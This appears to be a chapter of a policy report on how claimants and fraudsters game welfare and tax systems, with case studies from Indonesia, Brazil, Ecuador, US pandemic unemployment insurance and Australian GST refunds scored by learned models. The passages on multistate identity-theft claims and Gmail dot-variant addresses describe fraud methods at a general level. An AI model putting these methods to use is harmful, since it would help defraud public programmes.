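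For the 2015 census, the researchers randomly assigned two extra questions to each of Indonesia's 34 provinces. Households were asked either whether they had a flat-screen television or how many rooms their home had, and either how many active SIM cards they had or whether they had a modern toilet. The government didn't use the new answers to select beneficiaries, but households didn't know that. Officials had told every village that the census would help decide who got aid. Nearly all the asset questions from the previous census had come back in this one, so a family could expect the television question to return.

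About six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four items. In the provinces where the census had included the television question, households were 15 percent less likely to report owning a flat-screen set. Sales had not fallen, according to data from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90 percent of the market. At least 96 percent of the drop in reported ownership came from changes in what people told interviewers rather than what they bought. A year later the difference in reported ownership had disappeared. The SIM card question changed neither the survey answers nor the number of active cards that phone companies recorded, although the estimate for actual cards was less precise.

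This is good evidence that asset tests don't keep poor people from buying things, at least televisions. It comes from a large randomised experiment inside a working system, and it doesn't rely on households to report what they bought. But the sales data end in December 2016, so they would not show a family putting off a purchase as the next census drew near. The government also kept its formula secret, and a household that could not tell how much a television counted against it had little reason to go without one when hiding it from an interviewer was easier.

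For a while, the false answers also caused the later survey to understate what people owned in half the provinces. The survey had no connection with benefits, but the government uses it to calculate poverty rates.

### Splitting the household

In November 2021 Brazil replaced Bolsa Família, its main cash benefit for poor families, with a programme called Auxílio Brasil. It soon guaranteed each family at least R$400 a month, whatever its size, and in August 2022 the minimum rose to R$600. In an example from the federal audit court (Tribunal de Contas da União, 2023), a family of a mother with no income, a teenager and a five-month-old baby would have received R$335 under the programme's original rules, and a single adult with no income R$105. Under the new minimum, both received R$600.

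Three poor adults who lived together could now receive R$600 as one family or R$1,800 as three. Families registered themselves, and officials largely relied on what they declared. A mother with small children could not split her household this way, so the extra money went mostly to adults without children, although the law gave children priority.

The number of one-person families receiving the benefit rose from 1.8 million in December 2018 to 5.5 million in October 2022, according to the incoming government's transition team (IHU, 2022). The team said the number had been stable until late 2021. It had a political interest in criticising the outgoing government, but the audit court counted 4.92 million in August 2022. The court also estimated that in October 2022 the programme was paying 3.51 million more families than were eligible. Some of these had probably understated their income instead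 of splitting up, because eligible families received at least R$600 and those just above the poverty line of R$210 per person received nothing.

Some of the growth must have been honest, because people who really lived alone had little reason to register for R$105 and much more reason to register for R$600. The timing of the increase can't separate them from people who pretended to live alone, so auditors checked in person. CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023) describes visits by the federal comptroller's staff to 20 supposedly one-person households in the Federal District, which includes the capital, Brasília. Ten showed signs of more than one member, including shared income and expenses. The auditors warn that they did not choose the homes as a statistical sample, so the 50 percent rate should not be generalized to the whole country. The district's one-person registrations had risen from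 50,704 to 125,102 in less than two years, but its whole register had also nearly doubled.

The government began reviewing one-person registrations in November 2022. It started blocking payments in December, but planned to wait another year before removing people who had not corrected their records. Local managers in the Federal District told CGU that they struggled to carry out home visits, and that people removed from the register could sign up again at another office. When the managers could prove dishonesty, they preferred to leave the person on the register with the payment blocked.

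Brasil de Fato (2025) reported that the number of Bolsa Família beneficiaries registered as living alone had fallen to 3.9 million by February 2025, after the programme cut nearly a million of them. Some of those cut may not have lied about living alone. In 2023 the ministry also cancelled about a million Bolsa Família benefits because of incompatible income, according to a timeline on the government's website, gov.br.

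The new government brought back the Bolsa Família name in 2023 but kept the R$600 minimum, so a household could still get more money by splitting. It also stopped municipalities from adding one-person families once these made up 16 percent of beneficiaries. The ministry said this would correct the distortions of 2021 and 2022. The limit also shuts out people who really live alone if their municipality has reached it. Brasil de Fato reported that the investigative news agency Agência Pública had found 6.1 million one-person families on the register, including homeless people. Of these, 2.2 million did not receive the benefit, and some of them may meet every other requirement.

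The audit court recommended making payments more equal per person, which would remove most of the reward for splitting but create a reward for adding people. In Colombia, where household members counted towards the poverty score, there were stories of families borrowing children for the interview.

### Moving the untruth to an unchecked line

Third-party data, which the agency gets from someone other than the claimant, make many lies harder. Ecuador's tax authority began using such data on a large scale in 2011, which let it estimate a firm's revenue from card sales, customs records, bank interest and the purchases that other firms reported. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 firms that had declared less revenue than its estimate and asked them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the firms' returns before and after the emails.

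Most firms did nothing, and between 11 and 19 percent amended their returns, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

The firms that did respond paid close attention to what the authority knew. Emails about the 2009 and 2010 returns gave the authority's figure for the firm's revenue, and 36 percent of the firms that amended those returns entered exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their original report and the authority's figure. Emails about the 2008 returns mentioned a gap without giving its size, and firms that raised their reported revenue after those emails did so by only 36 cents per dollar. The emails that included the figure showed firms how much they needed to admit. That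 figure was a minimum because it left out most cash sales, so many firms probably still understated their revenue after the correction.

Ecuador taxes profit, which is revenue minus costs, and the authority had far less complete information about costs than about revenue. For each extra dollar of revenue they declared, firms reported an average of 96 cents in extra costs. In one sample email, the authority compared a firm's declared revenue of $190,500 with an official figure of $255,300. With an average response, that firm would have added about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs. Its taxable profit would have risen by about $2,400 and its tax by roughly $500, instead of the $12,800 increase it would have faced without the added costs.

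Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that firms commonly added both sales and expenses to correct an honest omission, such as a forgotten branch office. More than a quarter of the firms that received an email had originally declared no revenue at all, and over half of the gaps exceeded $50,000. If firms had left out part of an ordinary business, the added part should have been about as profitable as the part already declared, but the two profit rates were unrelated. Firms also tended to add costs that were hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs".

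Some of the added costs may have been real. Tax officials looked for firms with implausibly low profits relative to revenue, so a firm that hid revenue had a reason to hide some of its real costs too, to keep its profit rate looking normal. In 5 percent of the returns with tax due, firms had declared lower costs than supplier and customs records showed. Once such a firm had to declare its revenue, it could declare the hidden costs as well and add false ones if necessary. The authority would have needed a full audit to tell the real costs from the false ones, and the emails were supposed to make audits unnecessary.

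### What makes gaming large or small

Gaming depends partly on who supplies or records the information. A Colombian family could misstate its own answers, but an interviewer visited its home and could ask for birth certificates. An official at a computer could alter thousands of records without facing anyone. In Ecuador, firms corrected their reported revenue because their customers had also reported it, but offset the increase by claiming higher costs, which only the firms reported.

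Some features are also much easier to fake than others. A family can hide a television under a cloth, but not a dirt floor or a brick wall. Household membership is hard to check because two people at one address may or may not share their income. An official has to visit, and even then may have to take their word for it. The number of employees on the relief application was even easier to fake, since applicants only had to type a different number. Researchers who train models to expect manipulation describe this difficulty as the claimant's "cost" of changing each feature.

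Claimants then weigh that cost against the gain. A sole proprietor who typed ten instead of one gained $9,000. In Brazil, an extra registration could bring in R$600 a month. Colombian officials stood to gain votes, which mattered more in competitive elections. In Indonesia, a household that knew the formula and responded fully would have faced the equivalent of a 15 percent tax on its spending, enough to influence its choices. But the score combined 34 characteristics, and hardly anyone outside a small group of officials knew how much each one counted.

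That difference limits how far the reassuring Indonesian result applies. Any single item in the Indonesian score probably mattered little, and nobody could work out how much. The American grant and the Brazilian minimum each depended on one fact that claimants reported themselves, and the gain from changing it was public.

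## Imposter claims in pandemic unemployment insurance

In March 2020 the United States created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which relied on claimants' own word for nearly everything, including their identity. It attracted imposters on a scale that American benefit agencies had never faced.

### Unemployment insurance before 2020

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal guidelines. Before the pandemic, these programs paid people who had lost a job part of their former wages, usually for up to 26 weeks. Employers fund the benefits through a payroll tax, and the rate rises for those whose former workers claim often, which gives employers a reason to object to false claims. States could also check the wages on a claim against those the employer had reported.

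*Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon, 2024), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that fraud was complicated and brought in little money before the pandemic, when an imposter needed a former employer to confirm both the wages and the layoff. In most years, more than 10 percent of state payments were wrong, but fraud accounted for less than 3 percent of those wrong payments in the two years before the pandemic.

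### What the new programme left out

PUA covered people outside this system, such as the self-employed and gig workers. Congress wanted to pay them quickly, so the law let applicants certify that they qualified and required no proof of income or identity until early 2021. States couldn't use their usual checks because a self-employed person has no employer to report wages or dispute the claim.

The payments were also larger. Until the end of July 2020, a federal supplement added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, and PUA claimants could backdate their claims as far as early February. Ten backdated weeks with the supplement brought $6,000 at once, on top of the basic benefit, so an imposter could make a good profit even if the state stopped the claim after one payment.

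Claims arrived faster than states could examine them. In the last full week of March, California alone received 1,058,325 new claims, about five times the national total for a week in February. In April, following federal guidance, the state began paying some claims before confirming eligibility.

California suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in PUA and $1.3 billion in the regular programme that ran alongside it, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office in *The 2022-23 Budget*. The office thought the regular programme's figure too high and suggested that the true amount might be about $100 million out of $35 billion paid. The regular programme's employer checks probably explain much of the gap, though backdating also made PUA a more attractive target.

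### One operator, many claimants

Fraudsters started with stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which years of data breaches had made cheap to buy. They then filed claims under the same identity in several states. Nobody may draw benefits from two states for the same week, but a state can detect a double claim only by comparing its records with those of other states.

The Labor Department's inspector general had warned in 2002 that identity thieves could defraud several states from one place. In 2020 the department recommended that states use the Integrity Data Hub, which could match claims across states, but did not require it. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) reports that California and Florida had not adopted the hub's multistate check and that Texas had trouble exchanging data with it. In one case cited by ProPublica, a single Social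 Security number appeared on claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid a total of $222,532.

Operators also had to receive each state's messages without opening hundreds of email accounts. Gmail ignores full stops before the @ sign, so many versions of an address lead to one inbox, but state systems treated each version as a different person's. A ten-letter name has 512 versions, because each of the nine gaps between letters may or may not hold a full stop. Agari, an email security company, reported that a Nigerian group it calls Scattered Canary had used this method to file at least 174 claims in Washington state within a few weeks in spring 2020. Agari estimated that these claims could have cost up to $4.7 million, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a cybercrime news site.

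The same trick had already worked on tax refunds. IRS investigators told prosecutors they had traced 652 fraudulent refund applications to variants of one Gmail address, and that the agency had approved about $900,000 of the $1.6 million requested. Prosecutors accused a Nigerian official of using variants of that address to file more than 100 unemployment claims in Washington and others in ten more states. He had pleaded not guilty when ProPublica reported the case in 2021.

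Imposters often did not need to disguise their postal addresses. California processed 7.4 million claims over six months before it began flagging addresses with unusually many claims, and more than 1,700 claims came from a single address, according to the Los Angeles radio station KPFK's account of two state audits.

Finally, the operator had to collect the money. Prosecutors said the Nigerian official and his associates directed states to pay into accounts at Green Dot, an online service that quickly issues debit cards, or into the accounts of people who passed the money on for a fee. A federal investigator told KrebsOnSecurity that many states could not detect several payments going to one bank account, or claims for different people coming from one internet address. Often the name on the claim did not match the name on the account.

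With so few obstacles, filing became routine. A person familiar with one attack told ProPublica that a computer script had repeatedly filled out New York's application form. F5, a security company, said that other imposters hired low-paid workers abroad to type in the details, which could cost less than maintaining a script.

### Estimates from $33 billion to $135 billion

GAO published two estimates of the total loss, the first in *Unemployment Insurance* and the second in a 2023 report with the same main title. Hantz (2022) reported the Labor Department inspector general's figure in *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion*. Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024) published an academic estimate in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*.

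| Source | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, first estimate | over $60 billion | Applied the low end of the regular programme's 2021 fraud rate to pandemic benefits |
| GAO, 2023 | $100 billion to $135 billion | Checked a sample of payments against federal databases and modelled claims and economic conditions |
| Hantz | $45.6 billion | Added up payments to Social Security numbers with any of four suspicious features |
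| Khetan and colleagues | $32.7 billion | Multiplied the share of benefits reaching suspicious debit cards by regular and PUA benefits |

The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) first estimate was too low because GAO assumed that fraud was as common in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) as in the regular programme. Its second estimate covered every programme and put fraud at 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. The Labor Department said this was probably too high. The department's own figure for 2022, $2.2 billion, excluded all four emergency programmes, so it is hardly comparable with GAO's estimate.

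The inspector general also estimated improper payments of at least $191 billion by applying an error rate of 21.52 percent to the $888 billion paid. That estimate includes honest mistakes, so it does not measure the amount stolen.

Hantz's figure is a count of suspicious claims, so it measures something different from GAO's estimate. It covers claims using Social Security numbers that appeared in several states ($29.0 billion), were linked to suspicious email accounts ($16.3 billion), or belonged to federal prisoners ($267 million) or dead people ($139 million). An imposter who filed one claim in a living person's name with an ordinary email address fits none of these groups, so the count misses a lot of fraud. It may also include honest claims.

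Later audits asked states what they had found about some of the flagged claims. The states had confirmed fraud in 25 percent of the $1.6 million paid to 181 people who appeared to have claimed in several states. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported a share of 52 percent for 185 claims in dead people's names, and its *COVID-19* (2026) reported 20 percent for 160 claims under prisoners' numbers. These shares cannot be applied to the whole $45.6 billion because the samples came from states with high average payments and the auditors didn't check whether the states had judged the claims correctly.

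Khetan and colleagues looked for signs of fraud in 35 million transactions on about 84,000 debit cards that had received unemployment benefits, without relying on official findings of fraud. They used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without needing examples labeled as fraud. It first separated cards that had received unusually large benefits, then divided those by spending patterns, including what share was withdrawn as cash and how quickly. In the most suspicious group, the average wait between payment and withdrawal was 14 hours.

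The two suspicious groups received 11.3 percent of the benefits in the sample, which would be $32.7 billion of the $289.7 billion in regular and PUA benefits. That share is close to GAO's, and the dollar figure is lower mostly because Khetan and colleagues left out the weekly supplements and the other emergency programmes.

The agreement is encouraging, but the method can err in both directions. People who receive benefits on prepaid cards tend to be poorer and often have no bank account, so they may withdraw everything in cash for ordinary reasons. The algorithm could also miss an imposter who took one modest payment and abandoned the card. However, the suspicious cards were more common in cities with more reports of identity theft, as one would expect if many of them belonged to imposters.

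### Ending backdating and checking identities

In September 2020 California stopped backdating PUA claims automatically, and new applications to the programme fell steeply. The Labor Department advised all states to take similar precautions. Ending automatic backdating removed the large first payment that made quick fraud worthwhile, without requiring the state to identify fraudsters. It doesn't account for the whole fall, though, because that month California also stopped accepting multiple claims from one address, suspended new applications for two weeks and began using ID.me, a company that compares a claimant's photo or video with an identity document.

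Thirty states adopted identity checks at different times between March 2020 and September 2021, so Khetan and colleagues could compare changes in 23 of them with changes in states that had not yet adopted the checks or never did. In the six months after adoption, benefits paid to suspicious cards fell by 27 percent, and the number of such cards receiving benefits fell by 20 percent. Payments to ordinary cards did not fall significantly.

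ID.me's identity checks saved the adopting states an estimated $1.8 billion, while its contracts with state agencies came to less than $60 million. Still, nearly three-quarters of the suspicious money continued to be paid out. Identity checks don't test whether a real person is unemployed, and some suspicious cards may have belonged to honest people.

The study is less informative about inconvenience, because a two-week wait can't be seen in monthly payments. ID.me's chief executive said the company had sent more than 70,000 Californians to its video call centre in January 2021 alone, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The service was harder to use without a smartphone and worked only in English and Spanish.

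### Whether the fraud moved to other states

A state that blocks imposters may simply send them elsewhere. The forum users' talk of leaving Maryland for Pennsylvania suggests this, and ProPublica reported that Pennsylvania officials had noticed a rise in fraudulent claims. This evidence doesn't come from a company that sells fraud detection, but it shows only that some users intended to move and that fraudulent claims rose around the same time. Agari, which sells fraud detection, describes how the group Scattered Canary moved over a decade from classified-advert scams to tax refund fraud and then government benefit fraud, but doesn't establish that any new control caused these moves.

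The main analysis by Khetan and colleagues doesn't test whether identity checks displace fraud to states without them, and displacement could produce the same result. Suppose states with checks and states without them each lose $100 million a month to imposters as a group. If the checks push $15 million a month of fraud into the states without them, losses become $85 million in the states with checks and $115 million in the others. Losses are then 26 percent lower in the states with checks, almost exactly the effect the study found, although the total hasn't changed.

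Complete displacement seems unlikely, because an operator who already files in 40 states has few other states to move to. But some of the 27 percent probably moved, which would make the estimated savings too high.

Matching claims across all states would make it harder for imposters to file in several of them, provided that every state takes part. If eight of ten states share their claims, the system covers only 28 of the 45 pairs of states, or 62 percent. By September 2023, 51 of the 53 state and territorial agencies made some use of the Integrity Data Hub, which matches claims across states, but many sent it only initial claims. The hub had raised 1,232,628 flags on claims from March to October 2020. Nobody knows how many of those flags were right, because the Labor Department didn't collect the results of the states' investigations.

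### California's frozen claims

California delayed payments to honest workers while it was paying imposters. Staff reviewed about 40 percent of applications by hand, often because of a minor discrepancy in the applicant's details. They could process about 2,000 a day, but in the early summer of 2020 they were receiving 24,000. By September, 1.7 million claims were waiting. A team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged, and blamed a culture of "allowing fear of fraud to trump all other considerations".

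That month Bank of America froze 344,000 benefit debit cards. The state's Employment Development Department had no plan to unfreeze the cards of honest claimants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021).

In December the department hired a Thomson Reuters business to give fraud scores to nearly ten million claims that predated ID.me. Based on those scores, it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants, who had to verify their identity or lose their accounts permanently. An early KQED report, which put the number at 1.4 million, quoted an advocate who called it "the New Year's Eve freeze". The Legislative Analyst's Office later found that at least 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate.

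At most 45 percent of the stopped claims were therefore fraudulent. The true share may be lower, because an honest person who never managed to verify their identity would look the same as an imposter. The score still did far better than the manual reviews, in which only 0.2 percent of flagged claims proved fraudulent. The damage came largely from how California used the score. It cut off income that people were already living on and left them to prove who they were, whereas DWP has staff review high-scoring requests. The danger was already known, because Michigan had earlier used a computer system to accuse thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

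CalMatters (2023), a Californian news organisation, found that the department cut off benefits to more than three million other people for not sending documents it had asked for, while unopened mail piled up in its offices.

In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office advised lawmakers to reject new contracts for the Thomson Reuters tools, arguing that most of the fraud had hit programmes that no longer existed. The department's director replied that people were underestimating identity theft, according to the Associated Press' *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*. The California State Auditor (2021) had found that the department did not track how well any of its fraud tools worked, so neither side could point to good measurements.

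### Recovery and oversight since 2021

By May 2023 states had reported $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, and the amount recovered was about 1 percent of GAO's lower estimate of the fraud. After an imposter claim, the state has only a victim's name and an empty account, so there is usually nobody to bill. Federal investigators had brought charges in more than 1,200 cases by January 2023, whereas Hantz had flagged about a million Social Security numbers for claims in more than one state.

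The Labor Department reported giving states about $1.4 billion for fraud prevention and other improvements. Congress then cut hundreds of millions of dollars of this funding in the June 2023 debt-ceiling deal, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

Oversight has changed slowly. In April 2021 the department sent every state a list of suspicious claims but never required the states to report what they found. Wisconsin officials said they had not received the list of claims in dead people's names, and Mississippi's staff did not open theirs before the link expired. By mid-2025 the department had still not carried out the inspector general's recommendations to analyse state claims itself and to collect the results of investigations. It had said that it lacked the money for an analysis team and that such a team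 would duplicate the data hub.

A data exchange for checking claims against prison records opened to states in October 2021, but the June 2026 audit found that outdated systems and staff shortages had delayed states' access. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service now holds the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths, though states and agencies still have to consult it.

### Simple checks and learned models

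Most of the missing controls were simple comparisons. States could have looked for the same Social Security number in other states, removed the full stops from Gmail addresses before comparing them, and counted the claims that shared an address or bank account. California paid an estimated $810 million in prisoners' names because it did not regularly compare claims with inmate records. The inspector general found the multistate claims by pooling the states' data, which required subpoenas to every state. The obstacles were old computers, missing agreements and a law that required no proof.

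A learned model would have had little data to train on in spring 2020. Nobody had filed a PUA claim before, and past cases in the regular programme involved employees whose wages the state could check. The clustering method that Khetan and colleagues used doesn't need known cases of fraud, but it depends on how people spend their benefits, so it can't stop the first payment. Few imposters had to get past a learned model, so the episode offers little evidence of how well they would have done against one.

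California counted a regular claim as suspected fraud if the worker didn't respond to a request for documents or verification. Many of those workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, and others had tried to send documents and given up. A model trained on those records would learn to flag people who struggle with paperwork as well as imposters.

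## Tax refund fraud against learned risk scores

In January 2022 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) began scoring tax refund claims with two new learned models, when false claims were already increasing. It had a learned score as the fraud spread, unlike most of the American states that paid pandemic unemployment benefits. The fullest account is a February 2024 report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

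### How a fake business gets a refund

Australia's goods and services tax (GST) adds 10 percent to the price of most things. A registered business reports the tax it charged its customers and the tax it paid its suppliers on a business activity statement. It pays the ATO the difference or, if it paid more than it charged, gets the difference back. Suppose a new café spends $110,000 on ovens and fittings, including $10,000 of GST, and takes $22,000 from customers, including $2,000 of GST. The ATO owes it $8,000. (Amounts in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.)

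People imitated that café by registering businesses that didn't exist, submitting statements full of invented purchases and collecting the refunds. Promoters recruited them through social media and other channels, according to the ATO's *Statement on ANAO GST performance audit* (2024). The ATO counted more than 57,000 participants, 57 percent of whom were receiving a government benefit.

The ATO's *Operation Protego*, a running record of the court cases, shows how simple many of the claims were. One woman claimed more than $1.8 million of purchases for a party-planning business that reported little or no income. Others let someone else file for them. A man convicted in September 2026 said he had given his government login to a third party, who lodged the statements for a share of the money. Some of the 57,000 were victims of identity theft, but the ATO cannot say how many because it did not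 track them separately.

An honest start-up also has large purchases, few sales and a short history, and it needs its refund quickly. The law gave the ATO 14 days to process a refund, on the expectation that most checks would come after payment.

### High scores and few checks

The ATO had long assessed every GST refund for risk before paying it. In 2018 the inspector-general of taxation found its systems only "marginally better than random selection", according to Accountants Daily, citing the broadcaster ABC. Only 19 percent of the cases that staff examined before payment in 2017-18 produced a result, such as a correction or a penalty. That share rose to 40 percent in 2020-21 and 82 percent in 2021-22. An internal evaluation credited a new model introduced in May 2021 with better case selection, but the rise to 82 percent also coincided with the fraud wave, when almost any method of choosing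 cases would have found more fraud.

Two more models followed on 8 January 2022, one for identity crime and one for incorrect reporting. They gave each refund a risk score from 0 to 1, and the ATO later treated scores of 0.8 or more as high risk.

| Month in 2022 | Refunds scoring 0.8 or above |
|---|---|
| January | 9,732 |
| February | 17,084 |
| March | 31,537 |
| April (ATO stops all of them) | 35,642 |
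| May | 19,758 |
| June | 13,027 |
| July | 6,813 |

In the first three months, high scores had little effect on the number of checks because each division of the ATO kept to a planned number of cases. In 2020-21 the ATO examined 17,201 refunds before payment. At that pace it would have examined about 4,300 from January to March 2022, when the models gave high scores to 58,353. ANAO does not report how many the ATO actually examined in those months, but the ATO soon realised that the suspected fraud exceeded its normal capacity.

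The models were only part of the decision rule. A false claim could score 0.9 and the ATO would probably still pay it, because nobody was free to review it.

The ATO had other warnings. Tip-offs about GST fraud rose from 170 in 2020-21 to 2,280 in 2021-22, and the staff who read them by hand noticed the trend in November 2021, before the two models existed. Registrations also rose that month. From December, banks reported growing numbers of suspicious refunds. The ATO's emergency procedure covered only new kinds of fraud by third parties, and the ATO regarded this fraud as a known risk. ANAO found that the ATO had no procedure for any other kind of large-scale fraud.

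In April 2022 the Australian Taxation Office launched Operation Protego. It moved about 470 staff to the operation, stopped every high-risk refund for audit and cancelled GST registrations where it found no sign of a real business. It warned the public on 6 May.

### What the ATO stopped, billed and recovered

By 30 June 2023 the ATO had stopped $2.7 billion of suspect refunds before payment. It had also formally billed people for $2.0 billion. By the end of August it had recovered $123 million, about 6 percent of the amount billed, mostly through notices requiring banks to hand over money from customers' accounts. The ATO's *GST revenue performance* (2025), its review of 2024-25, says the rest is unlikely to be paid.

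The total fraud may have been larger. In the previous year's edition of *GST revenue performance* (2025), the ATO estimated activity statement fraud at $6.4 billion for 2021-22 alone. That estimate includes claims the ATO stopped in time and isn't limited to people caught in Operation Protego.

About 30 percent of participants tried to get a false refund a second time, and 10 percent tried a third time. An audit did not always deter them. One man submitted another claim after the ATO had concluded that he had no business, but the ATO stopped it. Another lodged 28 statements in 2021 under two registrations and kept changing his declared industry, from construction to computer repair to retail. The ATO paid six of the statements. The court summary doesn't explain the changes, but someone testing which industries got paid might do the same.

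The Australian National Audit Office reported that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had investigated 150 of its own officials. The ATO replied that most were former employees or contractors who had left before the suspected fraud, and that some were victims of identity theft. It confirmed that 12 had committed the fraud while working there. Neither the report nor the reply mentions staff leaking details of the models, and the scheme hardly required such leaks.

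Courts had convicted 178 people by 30 June 2026, about 0.3 percent of the participants, according to the ATO's *Convictions continue to climb for Operation Protego* (2026). Penalties and interest had reached about $300 million.

### Why the high scores fell

Between April and July 2022 the monthly count of high-scoring refunds fell by 81 percent. People may have been deterred because false claims had stopped paying and the police were making arrests. The ATO may also have left few participants able to claim by cancelling their registrations and locking the accounts of those who persisted. Or claimants may have learned to submit claims that scored below 0.8.

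The count of flagged refunds can't separate these explanations. The figures below are invented, but they roughly match the real counts:

| | April | July, with fewer false claims | July, with better-disguised claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40,000 | 7,500 | 27,000 |
| Share scoring 0.8 or above | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Flagged | 36,000 | 6,750 | 6,750 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 750 | 20,250 |

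The ATO would see 6,750 flagged claims in both July scenarios, but it would miss 27 times as many in one as in the other.

The ATO's success rate, the share of held refunds that led to a reassessment, is similarly ambiguous. It fell from 97 percent in 2021-22 to 78 percent in 2023-24, which could be because there was less fraud to catch or because the remaining fraudsters had learned to avoid a high score.

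Most of the fall was probably real. The participants were largely copying a ready-made method, and few of them could have worked out a learned score within three months. Anyone who experimented also risked an audit, a cancelled registration and a debt. But a fixed cut-off is easier to find when every refund above it is stopped than when only a few are checked, so an organised promoter with many clients would have had a better chance of finding it after April than before.

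The ATO has a rough estimate of losses that doesn't start from the flagged claims. The gross GST gap is the difference between what full compliance would bring in and what businesses pay before the ATO intervenes. It was $10.8 billion in 2021-22, including the $6.4 billion of activity statement fraud, and $11.2 billion the following year, although the ATO says non-compliance had returned to more normal levels. Either other losses grew by billions or the estimates are wrong by about that much. Undetected refund fraud could be part of the difference, but so could undeclared sales, and the ATO warns that the pandemic made these estimates less certain.

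### Sampling from every score band

In November 2022 the ATO began a programme that can measure what the models miss. It divided refunds into bands by score, picked cases at random from the bands and had staff review or audit them. Because selection within a band is random, staff may still examine a refund claimed by someone who has learned to score low.

Suppose two million refunds a year score below 0.8, and auditors find ten false ones in a random sample of 1,000. That suggests the models did not flag about 20,000 false refunds. With only ten cases, the true number could plausibly be between about 10,000 and 37,000, but even the low end would be worth knowing. If a second sample a year later showed a higher rate of false refunds while the number of high scores fell, claimants would be getting better at avoiding the models.

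The programme started too late to establish what happened between April and July 2022, because there was no earlier sample to compare it with. It also depends on auditors recognising false claims, which is easy when the business doesn't exist and much harder when the invoices look genuine.

The ATO planned to finish the evaluation by August 2023, but was running eight months late because of staffing, training and the complexity of the cases. *GST compliance* (2025), the ATO's review of 2023-24, reported that the evaluation was complete and that the data would show how the models perform in practice, but gave no error rates for any band. The ANAO has listed a follow-up audit only as a possibility, in *Australian Taxation Office's management and oversight of fraud control arrangements*.

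### Real companies with false invoices

The refund fraud that worries the ATO now involves real businesses. Related companies invoice each other for work that never happened, claim credits on the same purchase more than once, or report property deals at inflated prices. Some use a mismatch in accounting methods, where one company claims its credit as soon as it receives an invoice, while the related company that issued it owes no tax until it receives payment. Most of the reports concern property and construction, according to Wilson (2025) in *ATO, lawmakers demand urgent action as GST fraud skyrockets*.

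The liabilities that the ATO raised by checking refunds have shifted in the same direction. Between 2021-22 and 2023-24, they fell from $2.7 billion to $517 million for small businesses and rose from $86 million to $251 million for privately owned and wealthy groups. The same people are probably not behind both, since most Protego participants were on benefits and few can have owned groups of property companies. The ATO may be finding more of an older fraud now that its staff have time to look for it. Wealthy groups' refunds are also harder to judge. In 2023-24, 49 percent of those the ATO held did not lead to a reassessment.

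The ATO's *GST compliance* (2025) adds that in 2024-25 the agency improved its handling of repeated amendments to activity statements and of credits claimed after the four-year limit. Amendments had already been used in the fake-business scheme, where one person obtained more than $2.4 million through 28 original and amended statements. The ATO's *GST Compliance Program* (2025) reports that the agency is also checking more new registrants for signs of fraud. A change in the law has extended the time to process a refund from 14 days to 30. This is probably as important as any improvement to the models, because a risk score is of little use if the ATO must pay the refund before anyone can act on the score.

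### Stolen identities and American refunds

The United States has a longer record of refund fraud, mostly by impostors. A thief with somebody's name and Social Security number files an income tax return early in the season with invented wages and withholding, and collects the refund. For years employers' wage reports arrived too late for the IRS to compare them with early returns. Victims often learned of the theft when the IRS rejected their own returns as duplicates.

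GAO has published the agency's estimates for several years, in US dollars:

| Filing season | Attempted | Blocked | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $30.0 billion | $24.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 2014 | $25.6 billion | $22.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2016 | at least $12.2 billion | at least $10.5 billion | at least $1.6 billion |

The IRS changed its method between the first two estimates, so part of that drop may not be real. The later fall is still large, and the IRS had tightened its controls in the meantime. It checks returns with both handwritten rules and learned models, holds the suspicious ones and writes to the taxpayer to confirm who filed. From 2015 it allowed no more than three refunds to go to one bank account. Congress then required employers to send in wage reports by the end of January, starting in 2017, and delayed refunds that included certain credits until mid-February.

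The figures for fraud that got through can also miss thieves who used the victim's real wages. The IRS finds much of the fraud that got through after the filing season, when a refund it has paid turns out not to match the wage reports, and returns with real wages don't produce that mismatch.

Criminals went after real wage data. In 2015 the IRS shut down an online service that gave taxpayers their past tax records, because thieves had used personal details stolen elsewhere to answer its security questions. The agency eventually concluded that they might have reached more than 700,000 accounts. Other criminals emailed payroll staff, posing as a company executive, and asked for every employee's wage statement. Genuine figures make a false return look like the victim's usual one, so a filter trained on past filings is less likely to flag it.

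Some thieves turned to business returns. The IRS identified about 350 of these as possible identity theft in 2015, about 4,000 in 2016 and about 10,000 in the first five months of 2017. Better detection may account for some of the increase, because the IRS was only beginning to look for this kind of fraud.

The filters also stopped many honest people. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, reported that 63 percent of the returns the IRS held for suspected identity theft in 2018 were legitimate, as were 81 percent of those held for other suspected refund fraud. GAO found that of about 182,700 business returns the filters stopped between January 2017 and August 2019, 77 percent were not identity theft and only 4 percent were confirmed cases. The rest were still under review.

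These figures are the share of returns stopped by the IRS that were honest, and they are high partly because fraud is rare among tax returns. They also tend to rise as a filter succeeds, because some thieves give up and honest returns then make up more of those it stops. The IRS can reduce the harm to honest filers by confirming identities quickly, even where it cannot make the filter more precise.

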